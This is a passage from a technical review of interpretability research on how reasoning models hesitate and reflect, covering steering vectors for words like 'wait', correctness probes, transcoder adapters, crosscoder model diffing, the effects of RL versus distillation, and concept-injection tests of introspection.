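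This asymmetry might have more to do with being able to keep writing than with reflection. A model that has to answer at once can do little except repeat the wrong result, so the vector from "answer" to "wait" may largely represent being allowed to continue. When the researchers used the vector to search for other trigger words, they did find "Oops", which gave Gemma its best score, 70.3%. But for Qwen they also found "Then", which expresses no doubt and still scored 46.2%, ten points more than "Wait". The scoring rule also favours longer responses, since it counts a response as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it. In addition, the models were given the faulty solutions rather than producing them, and Chang and colleagues explicitly excluded a model's reflection on its own work from their study.

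Later methods try to isolate the reflection vector more cleanly before steering with it. *Reflection Steering* (2026) estimates a direction shared by reflective and ordinary reasoning steps and removes it from the vector, because steering with the uncorrected vector can remove useful information. The paper says that this addresses only one source of confusion. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes examples where the start of a reflection is unstable and removes the part of the activations that represents the content of the problem.

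### Steering reflection down

In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used steering to test how much reflection a reasoning model can do without. They divided traces into steps at blank lines, labelled a step as reflection if it contained a phrase like "Wait" or "Let me check", and computed difference-of-means vectors from the first token of each step. They also steered only at that token. Steering at every token damaged answers at much lower strengths, probably because each altered activation influences everything that follows.

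| Change after steering against reflection | GSM8K, points | GSM8K, tokens | MATH-500, points | MATH-500, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | −1.8 | −48.5% | −3.8 | −31.6% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | −0.1 | −43.2% | −2.2 | −32.2% |
| QwQ-32B | −0.1 | −32.4% | −0.3 | −20.9% |

Steering towards reflection raised accuracy on MATH-500 by less than one point in all three models and lengthened the traces by 33% to 75%. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that most reflections only confirm an answer. The results also match theirs on where reflection helps. Suppressing reflection lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 98.0% to 94.8% on problems it usually solved, but only from 12.5% to 12.3% on problems it usually failed.

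Steering changes the number of reflections on the same questions, so question difficulty doesn't confound the results as it does with simple correlations. Other kinds of reasoning also got somewhat shorter, but Yan and colleagues report that reflection tokens fell two to three times as much.

### Signs of a wrong answer

If doubt triggers reflection, the activations that go with reflection should contain some information about whether the answer is right. Yan and colleagues tested this on GSM8K. At the end of each trace, they measured the activations along the reflection directions of all layers and trained a logistic regression on them to predict whether the answer was correct. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 for random guessing).

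| AUROC | Reflection directions | Last layer's activation | Wrong answers, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 0.772 | 0.736 | 130 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 0.850 | 0.716 | 64 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.564 | 0.555 | 46 |

Activation along the reflection directions predicts correctness in the two distilled models, but barely in QwQ. The last column, calculated from the models' accuracy on the 1,319 test questions, shows how few errors were available for this analysis. The comparison with the last layer is also uneven, because the reflection directions come from every layer. Random directions from all layers would be a better baseline.

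Yan and colleagues take the result as a sign that uncertainty triggers reflection. They also report that the model's next-token probabilities were more spread out just before a reflection than in other steps, though the two groups overlapped a good deal. But question difficulty could explain both results.

Problem difficulty is a confound for most probes of correctness. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on nine models, including DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen. With Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.953 on new problems, against 0.674 for the model's stated confidence. With the distilled model, the probe reached 0.852. Yuan and colleagues describe this as hidden awareness of errors. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-3B, however, activations from the first step predicted the outcome almost as well as those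 from the whole trace (0.787 and 0.800). A model has had little chance to make an error by the first step, so the probe may mostly detect that a problem is hard.

Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty. In Qwen2.5-3B, wrong attempts still got higher error scores on average. In the distilled model, wrong attempts got slightly lower scores, but only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports that activations early in the reasoning add little to predictions of correctness across questions after accounting for difficulty, but can still separate right from wrong answers to the same question. There seems to be a real signal of correctness, but it is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

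The signal is more useful in some studies than in others. Yuan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B attempt each problem 12 times. Choosing the attempt with the best probe score gave 62% accuracy, while a majority vote gave 75%. On factual questions, a probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) nearly matched majority voting and gave more accurate confidence estimates than the model did in words. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) describes an earlier method that applies a probe to each section of a reasoning trace, originally to stop the model once its answer was probably right.

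Yuan and colleagues also tried to correct the reasoning itself. Removing the error direction from the activations moved accuracy up or down by a few points at most, apart from a six-point drop in the smaller model at the highest strength. Mixing in activations from a correct trace reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero in the worst case. Their conclusion that the signal is diagnostic but not causal goes too far, because mixing the activations of two traces also scrambles which numbers and which step the model is working on. The signal could also prompt a model to check its work without indicating the right answer.

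### Confidence and the decision to stop

In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested the link between doubt and backtracking directly. They used three 32-billion-weight reasoning models: Olmo 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek's distilled Qwen. After each candidate answer in a trace, they inserted a sentence asking for the model's confidence from 0 to 9, then computed a difference-of-means vector between high and low ratings. They did not use the words that followed the candidate in the original trace, so the vector could not just be a predictor of the word "wait".

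Steering with this vector at the end of a candidate answer nevertheless changed what the models wrote next. Lowering confidence raised the probability of a word such as "wait" or "but" by 36 to 42 percentage points, and raising confidence reduced it by 22 to 34 points. Keeping confidence high for the rest of the trace made the models write 1,323 fewer tokens on average and give about four fewer candidate answers, with little loss of accuracy.

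A second vector, computed from the difference between final candidates and earlier ones, controlled backtracking equally well but hardly changed the stated confidence. The two vectors were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 in the layers that mattered most. A plausible explanation is that confidence is one input to the decision to backtrack, while the second vector acts closer to the choice of the next word. In Olmo 3, for example, it directly promotes the marker that ends the reasoning.

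Cheng and colleagues also measured activations along the confidence direction without steering. In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, activations at candidate answers were further towards high confidence when the model was about to stop, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. The correlation was zero in the distilled model, although steering also worked in that model. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 were both trained with RLVR, so reinforcement learning may strengthen the connection between confidence and stopping. This is only a suggestion, because the study included just one distilled model and no base models.

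### Does the model use the direction by itself?

Successful steering does not prove that a model normally uses the steered direction. The distilled model in that experiment responded strongly to a direction that had little to do with its usual decisions. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, 2026) found the same problem in two simple language tasks, changing verbs to the past tense and translating English into Spanish. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical difference between the model's activations when it was doing the task and when it was not. Vectors the size of that difference had almost no effect. Ward and colleagues' vector also worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones, though they suggest this is because other signals normally act along with it.

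Shih and colleagues also provide an example of stronger evidence. They trained a model to keep track of a changing state, then altered its internal record of that state without changing the text. The model usually applied the next operation to the altered state, so the later computation must have used that record. A similar experiment on reflection would alter the representation of one correct step to make it look doubtful, then test whether the model went back to that step. None of these steering experiments on reflection does this. They measure how often the model reflects, how much it writes and how accurate it is, but not whether it reconsiders the right step.

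In their survey, Hu and colleagues agree with Venhoff and colleagues that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. The steering experiments support a more limited claim, that some representations relevant to reflection exist before the training and that the training changes how the model uses them. The most direct evidence is that Ward and colleagues' vector comes from the base model but affects only the distilled one. This evidence covers a single pair of models, and the distilled model was made from the base model without reinforcement learning. A model also needs more than a representation of doubt to correct its errors. The base model may lack the mechanism that makes a model recheck the problem when in doubt, and training could have created that mechanism. To find it, researchers have to compare the two models component by component, for instance by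 combining parts of both in a hybrid model.

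## Comparing the model's computation before and after training

Model diffing is the comparison of a model's internals before and after training. Fine-tuning can change billions of weights by tiny amounts, so researchers can learn almost nothing from a list of the changed weights and need to compare units larger than single weights. Some break the difference into small pieces that a person can read one at a time. Others try to turn the base model into the trained one with as few additions as possible, and treat those additions as what the model learned in training.

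### A sparse correction to the base model

Researchers call the small neural network in each layer of a language model an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied how reasoning training changes the MLPs. They kept each MLP from the base model and trained a simpler component, the transcoder adapter, to supply the difference:

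trained MLP(x) ≈ base MLP(x) + T(x)

T(x) = D × ReLU(Ex + b) + c

Here x is the activation that enters the MLP. Each row of E tests x for one pattern, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. When the pattern is present, the adapter adds the matching column of D. A pattern and its output together make a feature.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and a feature had input weights (1, −1), a bias of −1 and output weights (0, 0.5). For the activation (4, 1), the feature's score would be 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so it would add 2 × (0, 0.5) = (0, 1). For the activation (1, 2), the score would be 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, and the feature would add nothing because the score is negative.

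Training penalises an adapter when its output or activations differ from the trained model's. It also penalises each active feature, which keeps the correction sparse. The adapter used for most of the analysis averages 1.4 active features per token, whereas a dictionary that describes a whole MLP typically needs 20 to 200.

Hu and colleagues made adapters for two pairs of models. One pair is Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from it. The other is Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. For the smaller pair, they checked how often each version's most likely next token differed from the distilled model's:

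| Version | Different top token, % |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2 |
| Distilled model with base MLPs | 28.5 |
| The same, plus the sparsest adapter | 13.6 |
| The same, plus the densest adapter | 9.2 |
| Distilled model with base MLPs fine-tuned to match it | 8.5 |

With an adapter, the base MLPs also produced the long responses typical of a reasoning model, running to thousands of tokens. The 32-billion-weight version nearly matched QwQ's accuracy. The smaller version was less accurate than the distilled model, but so was the model whose MLPs were fine-tuned directly, probably because Hu and colleagues trained both on QwQ's traces, while the distilled model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's.

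They also replaced only some of the layers at a time. The output came closer to the trained model's as they replaced fewer layers, so later layers do not seem to be compensating for errors made by earlier ones.

All of these versions keep the trained model's attention steps. The version with trained attention, base MLPs and no adapter showed little sign of long reasoning, so the changes in attention are not sufficient for it, though they may be necessary.

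### What the changes look like

Hu and colleagues used a language model to sort the smaller adapter's features into classes by the texts that activate them. They then removed each class and measured the effect on four benchmarks. The full adapter averaged 55.2% accuracy and 7,216 tokens per response on these benchmarks.

| Class of feature | Share of features, % | Change in accuracy when removed, points | Change in length when removed, tokens |
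|---|---|---|---|
| General language, such as punctuation and common words | 48 | −2.7 | −2,240 |
| Mathematics, science and code | 37 | −1.7 | −1,186 |
| Reasoning behaviour | 9 | −2.9 | −4,422 |

Most of the changes in the MLPs do not seem related to reflection. This is not very surprising, because DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples contained a lot of ordinary mathematics and prose as well as expressions of doubt and checks of the reasoning.

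Removing the reasoning features reduced accuracy at least as much as removing either the language or the subject features, which are much larger classes. The language and subject features do affect accuracy more relative to their effect on length, as Hu and colleagues point out. The reasoning class is also broader than hesitation, since it includes features that respond to particular stages of an argument, such as revisiting an assumption.

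The feature labels, which were written by a language model, fit the features only loosely. They scored 0.82 to 0.84 at identifying a feature's strongest examples, where 0.5 is guessing, but 0.69 to 0.73 on a random sample of the texts that activate the feature.

### The circuit behind "wait"

Because an adapter runs beside the base MLPs, researchers can trace which features contributed to a particular word. Hu and colleagues did this for a problem from AIME 2025 that asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. After about 1,100 tokens, the distilled model correctly concludes that the bases are 21 and 49, which sum to 70, but its most likely next token is "Wait".

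Most of the push towards "Wait" came from features that directly raise the probability of hesitation tokens. These features received very little input from the rest of the adapter, except from "template" features, which respond only to the formatting around the user's question. The rest of their input came from the text through the base model's MLPs. Earlier uses of "wait" in the trace also made another "wait" more likely.

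To test this account, Hu and colleagues removed the 4,812 features that strongly promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", along with 811 template features. Together these make up 2.5% of the adapter. Removing them cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved response length. Accuracy did not change on MATH-500, AMC 2023 or GPQA Diamond, but it fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025, a difference of about two problems.

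Adding the same features to the distilled model with base MLPs brought "wait" back to 5.5 uses per 1,000 tokens and restored about three quarters of the length. The template features alone produced only 0.2 uses per 1,000 tokens, and the hesitation features alone produced 1.5, so the behaviour needs both. Plausibly, the template features signal that the model is in a reasoning conversation, and the hesitation features respond to that signal.

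As expected, removing the features that promote "wait" makes the word rare. The changes in length and accuracy are more informative, since changing even 50,000 random features had smaller effects on length and on the use of "wait". Hu and colleagues also subtracted half of each selected feature's output from the distilled model itself. Its responses became shorter too, but its accuracy fell somewhat more. The intervention is crude, and subtracting the full output made the text incoherent.

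### Whether anything checks the answer

The trace for "Wait" contained no adapter feature that verified the answer or expressed uncertainty, and the number 70 contributed almost nothing. Hu and colleagues found similar patterns when the model hesitated mid-reasoning and when it encountered a typo in the question. They conclude that the changes trigger hesitation by reflex rather than implement verification.

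The model may still check its answer, because an adapter contains only what training changed in the MLPs. If the base model already computes something like "this step looks doubtful", training only has to connect that signal to the word "wait", and the adapter will show the connection but not the check. Two results fit this account well. Ward and colleagues found that steering with a direction from a base model caused backtracking only in the distilled model, and Kou and colleagues found that an OLMo base model wrote "wait" more often after a planted error.

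The check could also be in the attention steps, which come from the trained model and are not broken down by the adapter. Park and colleagues reported that attention heads take on new roles after supervised fine-tuning. The model could therefore have learned to compare the answer with the question without that comparison appearing as an adapter feature.

Deliberately inserting an error would be a better test than using a correct answer such as 70, which contains no error to detect. If the hesitation features activate more strongly after the error, researchers could trace the extra input back through the base MLPs and attention steps to the components that detected it.

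### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff and colleagues tried to reproduce a reasoning model's accuracy by steering its base model, an approach they call constructive model diffing. They assume that a reasoning model needs mechanisms, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and a sense of when to use each one. Their method has three steps:

1. Average the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its traces and sort the sentences into a few categories, usually between 5 and 15. A small sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation with a few learned directions, does the sorting.
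2. Run the base model over the same traces and find the places where the two models would write different tokens. For each category, train a steering vector that moves the base model towards the reasoning model's choice.
3. Let the base model write, with the reasoning model running alongside. Wherever the two disagree about the next token, pick the category from the reasoning model's activation and add that category's vector to the base model.

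The result is a hybrid whose weights are the base model's. Its recovery is

(hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model accuracy − base accuracy)

In the October 2025 version of the paper, hybrids recovered up to 91% of the gap, which suggested that base models already have the mechanisms and that models learn through training when to use them. The 2026 ICML version covers nine pairs of models and separates them by training method. Open-Reasoner-Zero models, trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, recovered about 76% on average, while DeepSeek's distilled models recovered 11%.

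| Reasoning model | MATH-500: base, % | Hybrid, % | Reasoning model, % | Average recovery on three benchmarks, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | −2 |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | −3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 19 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 20 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95 |
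| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 81 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 62 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 68 |
| QwQ-32B (SFT, then reinforcement learning) | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 20 |

The published scores average 8.5% for the four distilled models, and 11% only if QwQ is included. The contrast is large with either average.

Venhoff and colleagues now limit their original conclusion to reinforcement learning and add that distillation installs new mechanisms. They argue that reinforcement learning strengthens what the model already does, while a distilled model has to imitate a teacher that may use methods the student has not learned. They suggest that recovery is higher for the larger distilled models because larger base models have already learned more of the teacher's methods.

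The 32-billion-weight models give the fairest comparison because all three start from Qwen2.5-32B and end with similar scores. Steering added 20.7 points on MATH-500 for Open-Reasoner-Zero and about 5 for each of the other two. Small models are less informative, since the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero model gained only 9.3 points from training and there was little improvement for its hybrid to recover.

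Control experiments on two Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs showed that the vectors' benefit does not come just from perturbing the base model. Choosing a category at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and random vectors made the hybrids worse than the base model.

Some of the accuracy figures are doubtful. The distilled 1.5-billion-weight model scored 93.4% on MATH-500 with a limit of 2,048 tokens, even though a tight limit should lower the score of a model that writes long traces. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 84.9%. The language model used for grading may have graded its answers too leniently. Qwen2.5-32B also scored lower on GSM8K than Qwen2.5-14B (69.5% against 77.3%), probably because of its prompt or the way it usually answers. Some of what steering recovered may have been an ordinary ability to finish a solution.

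The choice of models is a bigger problem for the question of reflection. Kou and colleagues found that Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B hardly ever opens a reflection with "wait" or a similar word. The high recovery for reinforcement learning therefore comes from models that rarely reflect in a recognisable way. It is much weaker evidence about how a model learns to correct itself than about how these models got better at solving mathematics problems.

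### Old hesitation and new skills in the same model

Hu and colleagues traced the word "wait" and found that hesitation in a distilled model relies largely on the base model's computation. Venhoff and colleagues, who tried to reproduce accuracy, concluded that distillation installs new mechanisms. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different things.

Hesitation and accuracy seem to depend partly on different changes. When Hu and colleagues removed the hesitation circuit, the distilled model's adapter kept most of its accuracy. If distillation taught the model new ways to do algebra, those methods would be among the other 97.5% of the features or in the attention steps. In that case, a hybrid could learn to hesitate like the distilled model and still fail at the mathematics.

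This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two studies did not examine the same distilled model. Venhoff and colleagues could test it on their existing hybrids by counting reflections as well as correct answers. If hybrids built from distilled models produce reflections at a normal rate but remain inaccurate, the two findings are compatible.

"New" also means less in these results than it might seem to. An adapter feature shows that an MLP's output changed, but Hu and colleagues note that the output may be an old one in a slightly different direction. Low recovery shows that a dozen or so vectors, all added at one layer, could not reproduce the effects of training. Thousands of small improvements to existing skills might be as hard to reproduce this way as new skills. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method of finding vectors may explain the low recovery.

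Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) also separated reflective text from accuracy in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, using students of about 1 billion weights or fewer. They trained the students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix, here limited to 16 directions. Each teacher was a blend of a reasoning model and a model that gives short answers. As the short-answer model's share of the blend grew, the teacher abruptly stopped writing long traces, and the students' corrections changed direction most at around the same point.

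Kim and colleagues then took the directions that students shared before that point and removed them from the students of the pure reasoning models. Hesitation words fell to between 0.2% and 10% of their earlier rate. The average response to MATH-500 problems shrank from 4,820 tokens to 1,075, and accuracy rose from 13.9% to 24.7%.

Distillation had made the students worse than they were before any training, when they scored 26.9%, and many of their long responses looped. The rise in accuracy therefore does not mean that reflection is harmful in general. It is also unclear whether the directions are specific to reflection, because removing the largest parts of the correction, or random directions within it, often worked nearly as well. For two of the three pairs of teacher models, removal mostly returned the student to its untrained behaviour.

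### Features that belong to one model

A crosscoder describes the activations of two or more models with one shared set of features. Each feature has a single strength for a given token but a separate output direction in each model. If |b| and |t| are the sizes of its directions in the base and the trained model, the trained model's share of the feature is

|t| / (|b| + |t|)

A share of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally. If the feature's size is 1 before training and 3 after, the share is 0.75. A share near 1 suggests that the feature exists only after training.

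In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) applied this method to three of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. The base and distilled models had most features in common. Among the features most specific to the distilled models, some responded to self-reflection and others to checking a calculation. Removing the relevant features made the distilled model much less likely to write "Wait" and barely affected the base model. But they removed only features with a share above 0.5, which by definition matter more to the distilled model, so part of this difference comes from how they selected the features.

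Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for features that promote or suppress the word "wait". They estimated how much each of 32,768 features affected the word's probability in DeepSeek's distilled Llama-3.1-8B, then kept the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most. The suppressing group had more features specific to the distilled model than the promoting group, so training may also teach a model when not to produce "wait".

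Steering with some of the suppressing features made the model return to its first approach, express uncertainty or wrap up its answer, whereas steering with many of the promoting features produced only "wait wait wait". These examples came from a single prompt. On 100 problems from MATH-500, accuracy was 81% without steering, 79% to 84% with each of three suppressing features, and 61% with one promoting feature. Steering with any of the four made responses longer.

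Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics data, with either SFT or reinforcement learning. SFT produced many features found almost only in the trained model, and most of the strongest ones appeared early. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer, and the ones that stood out kept changing during training. These results agree with the contrast Venhoff and colleagues found, and are stronger evidence for it because both methods used the same starting models and data.

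Shi and colleagues also identified 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger that they believe make reinforcement learning carry over to other subjects. They tested these features on questions that the base model got wrong and the model trained with reinforcement learning got right. Switching the features off made the trained model fail 14% to 46% of these questions, and strengthening them in the base model corrected 12.5% to 56% of its answers. But almost any disturbance would tend to lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's, because the trained model started with every answer right and the base model with every answer wrong. On multiple-choice questions, a changed answer is also sometimes right by luck.

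### When copying a teacher adds no features

SFT does not always create new features. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-weight Qwen before and after on-policy distillation with three different teachers. In this form of distillation, the student trains on traces it writes itself, as in reinforcement learning, and the teacher scores each token. No feature appeared or disappeared, and the activation frequency of more than 98% of the frequently used features changed by less than 20%.

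The larger changes were mostly on words where a reasoning trace changes direction. With a teacher trained with reinforcement learning, a feature for "Wait" became active 35% less often in the student, almost exactly matching the teacher. However, the student had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it had probably learned to use words like "Wait" before this experiment.

A second experiment avoids that problem. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on traces written by a related 4-billion-parameter model. This ordinary SFT also added no features and only changed how much the model used its existing ones. When they applied the same changes to the original model without fine-tuning it, its average accuracy rose from 18.6% to 21.3%. Applying the changes to the wrong features lowered it to 15.9%. Changing how a model uses its existing features can therefore improve its answers,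 although the 2.7-point gain is small and uncertain.

Yu and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Shi and colleagues' because their examples came from a model closely related to the student, while Shi and colleagues used examples from a separate, stronger model. If so, how similar the teacher's habits are to the student's may matter more than whether the training is SFT or reinforcement learning.

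The type of crosscoder may also affect the results. The three other crosscoder studies kept their features sparse with a penalty that can make shared features look specific to one model. Troitskii and colleagues warn about this, and Yu and colleagues used a different method to avoid it. The penalty may have inflated the number of new features Shi and colleagues found, but it does not easily explain why they found more after SFT than after reinforcement learning, since they used it for both.

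### Features that follow the wording

A feature that seems to represent self-reflection may only detect the word "wait". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma and Liang (2026) tested features that are more active in reasoning traces than in other text, using 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In many cases, inserting a few associated tokens into ordinary text activated 45% to 90% of the features. For the rest, they used a language model to find texts without reasoning that activated the features, and paraphrases of reasoning that deactivated them.

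This casts more doubt on the labels than on the interventions. Removing Hu and colleagues' 5,623 features shortens responses regardless of how those features are labelled. But Baek and Tegmark's "self-reflection" features may well respond to the word rather than to any reconsideration, and the classes in the adapter study depend on the same kind of labelling.

The problem could also hide real verification. Ma and Liang show in a simplified mathematical analysis that methods like these can favour simple, unchanging cues over behaviour that varies from case to case. The word "wait" looks the same in every problem, but checking a sum may have little in common with checking a proof. A model could spread its checks over many features, and a person reading them one at a time might label them all as mathematics. Failing to find a verification feature is therefore weak evidence that the training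 taught no verification.

### New strategies from reinforcement learning

Behavioural tests also support the view that reinforcement learning mainly redeploys old abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares how many problems models solve when they have many attempts and need only one right answer. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen solved many more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had. The paper concludes that models trained with reinforcement learning, unlike distilled models, solve only problems that the base model can already solve.

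Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found an exception in a setting where they knew all of the model's training data. They invented a language of 20 symbols with rules for replacing a symbol with a string or the string with the symbol. For example, if a rule expands b into dff, the model can also contract dff to b. They pretrained a small model on random chains of single steps, then used GRPO to train it to contract a long string to one target symbol. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so answers with invalid steps could also be rewarded.

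The model had only 256 tokens, and on harder problems the usual route of single steps did not fit. It needed shortcuts, of which two kinds are valid:

- A macro step combines consecutive steps. If ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model can go straight from bae to a.
- A parallel step makes independent contractions at once, such as from dffae to bc.

Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest level and none of the 32 at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts. During training, it first became better at single steps. Macro steps then became more common and overtook single steps after about 12,500 iterations. By the end, the model had used most of its macro steps before, so it had built up a stock of shortcuts instead of guessing a new one each time.

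Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own successful attempts. The model improved faster at first than with GRPO, but then levelled off and produced many invalid shortcuts. The difference arises because GRPO also learns from failed attempts. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to repeat the step because it appears in two successes. GRPO makes the step less likely because it appears in a larger share of the failures (75%) than of the successes (50%).

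The new strategies still depended on pretraining. When the pretraining data rarely contained several contractions in a row, macro steps never became established. Showing the model more isolated contractions did not help. Reinforcement learning seems to have needed existing routines to shorten.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, using made-up names for the logical operations. After SFT on single steps, the model rarely solved problems that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each problem. It also correctly used a shortcut that neither stage of training had demonstrated or required, on 7 of 9 circuits. However, Qwen3-4B's pretraining data surely included Boolean algebra, so the model may have matched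 the made-up names to rules it had already learned.

These results are compatible with the hybrid experiments if "new" means a new combination of old steps. The two larger Open-Reasoner-Zero hybrids recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap on the two harder mathematics benchmarks, so training may have produced combinations that a few steering vectors cannot reproduce. Reinforcement learning might also combine old steps into a routine for checking answers, but neither task required the model to reconsider anything. Abdulsalam and colleagues audited the written steps, not the activations, so a macro step could be a single new computation or two old ones that the model carries out before it writes anything down.

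## Training models to notice and report their own internal states

A model can correct "17 × 4 = 58" in its reasoning trace just by reading the text, so the correction does not show that the model has information about its own internal state. To show that, the model would have to report something about its activations that the text does not reveal, such as that a researcher has just altered them. Models also use activations to read text, so the distinction depends on where the information comes from. One test is to give the same text to a copy of the model with unaltered activations. If the copy makes the same correction, the text contained enough information to make it.

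### Returning to the topic

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* applies this test to models that recover from steering partway through an answer. The experimenters asked Llama-3.3-70B and four smaller models 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and used steering vectors to push the answers towards unrelated topics. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while they boosted a feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability.

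Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The smaller models recovered less than 1% of the time. Without steering, no model started again in any of 7,892 answers.

The experimenters then had an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B continue the openings of off-topic answers. The copy restarted the answer in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, so reading off-topic text can be enough to trigger a correction. About 95% of its corrections improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

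After a model corrects itself, something beyond the presence of an on-topic opening may help it stay on topic. Under continued steering, the text after a correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 when the experimenters supplied an on-topic opening of the same length. But they used only episodes in which the correction had already improved the answer, which biases the first score upward.

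They also searched for features involved in recovery by comparing answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one, and found 26. Setting these features to zero cut the share of answers with repeated attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features of similar strength did not reduce it. These 26 features contribute to recovery, but they don't look like a dedicated monitor, because about half were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, and some have labels related to document formatting.

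Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic recoveries raised the number of recovery attempts but not their success rate, even when these examples made up 90% of the training data. Similarly, instructing Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track raised repeated attempts to 31.7% but left the success rate about the same. The experimenters did not steer the 8B model during fine-tuning, so it could not learn what steering does to its activations.

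### Concept injection

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, devised a test in which the text cannot give the answer away. The method, called concept injection, works as follows:

1. The experimenter records a model's activations on a text with some property, such as being all in capitals, and subtracts its activations on a similar text without it.
2. A prompt tells the model that someone may inject a "thought" into its activations, and asks whether it detects one.
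3. The experimenter adds the vector while the model answers, or adds nothing.
4. The model succeeds if it reports a thought before mentioning the concept, and then names the concept correctly.

The prompt is the same with and without the injection, so a difference in the first words of the answer must come from the activations. Claude Opus 4.1 linked the capitals vector to loudness or shouting. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials.

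A correct report may still involve very little self-knowledge. If a model starts with "I am thinking about" and an injected concept pushes it to say "love", the sentence will be accurate even if the model did not represent its own state before finishing it. Lindsey asks whether the model detects anything unusual because answering takes a step beyond naming the concept, but does not claim to have shown directly that the model represents its own state.

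Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to reflection. The experimenter put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's answer and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. When the experimenter also injected a vector representing "bread" into Claude's activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. The text was identical in both cases, so Claude's judgement of its own output depended partly on its earlier activations.

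The main result did not replicate in an independent test on Llama-3.1-405B, which had no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80. With weak injections, the text stayed coherent but the concept did not appear. Strong injections made the model repeat the concept in nonsense sentences. The test used only two concepts and a compressed copy of the model, so it does not prove that Llama lacks the ability, but it makes it unlikely that size and ordinary chat training are enough to produce the ability reliably.

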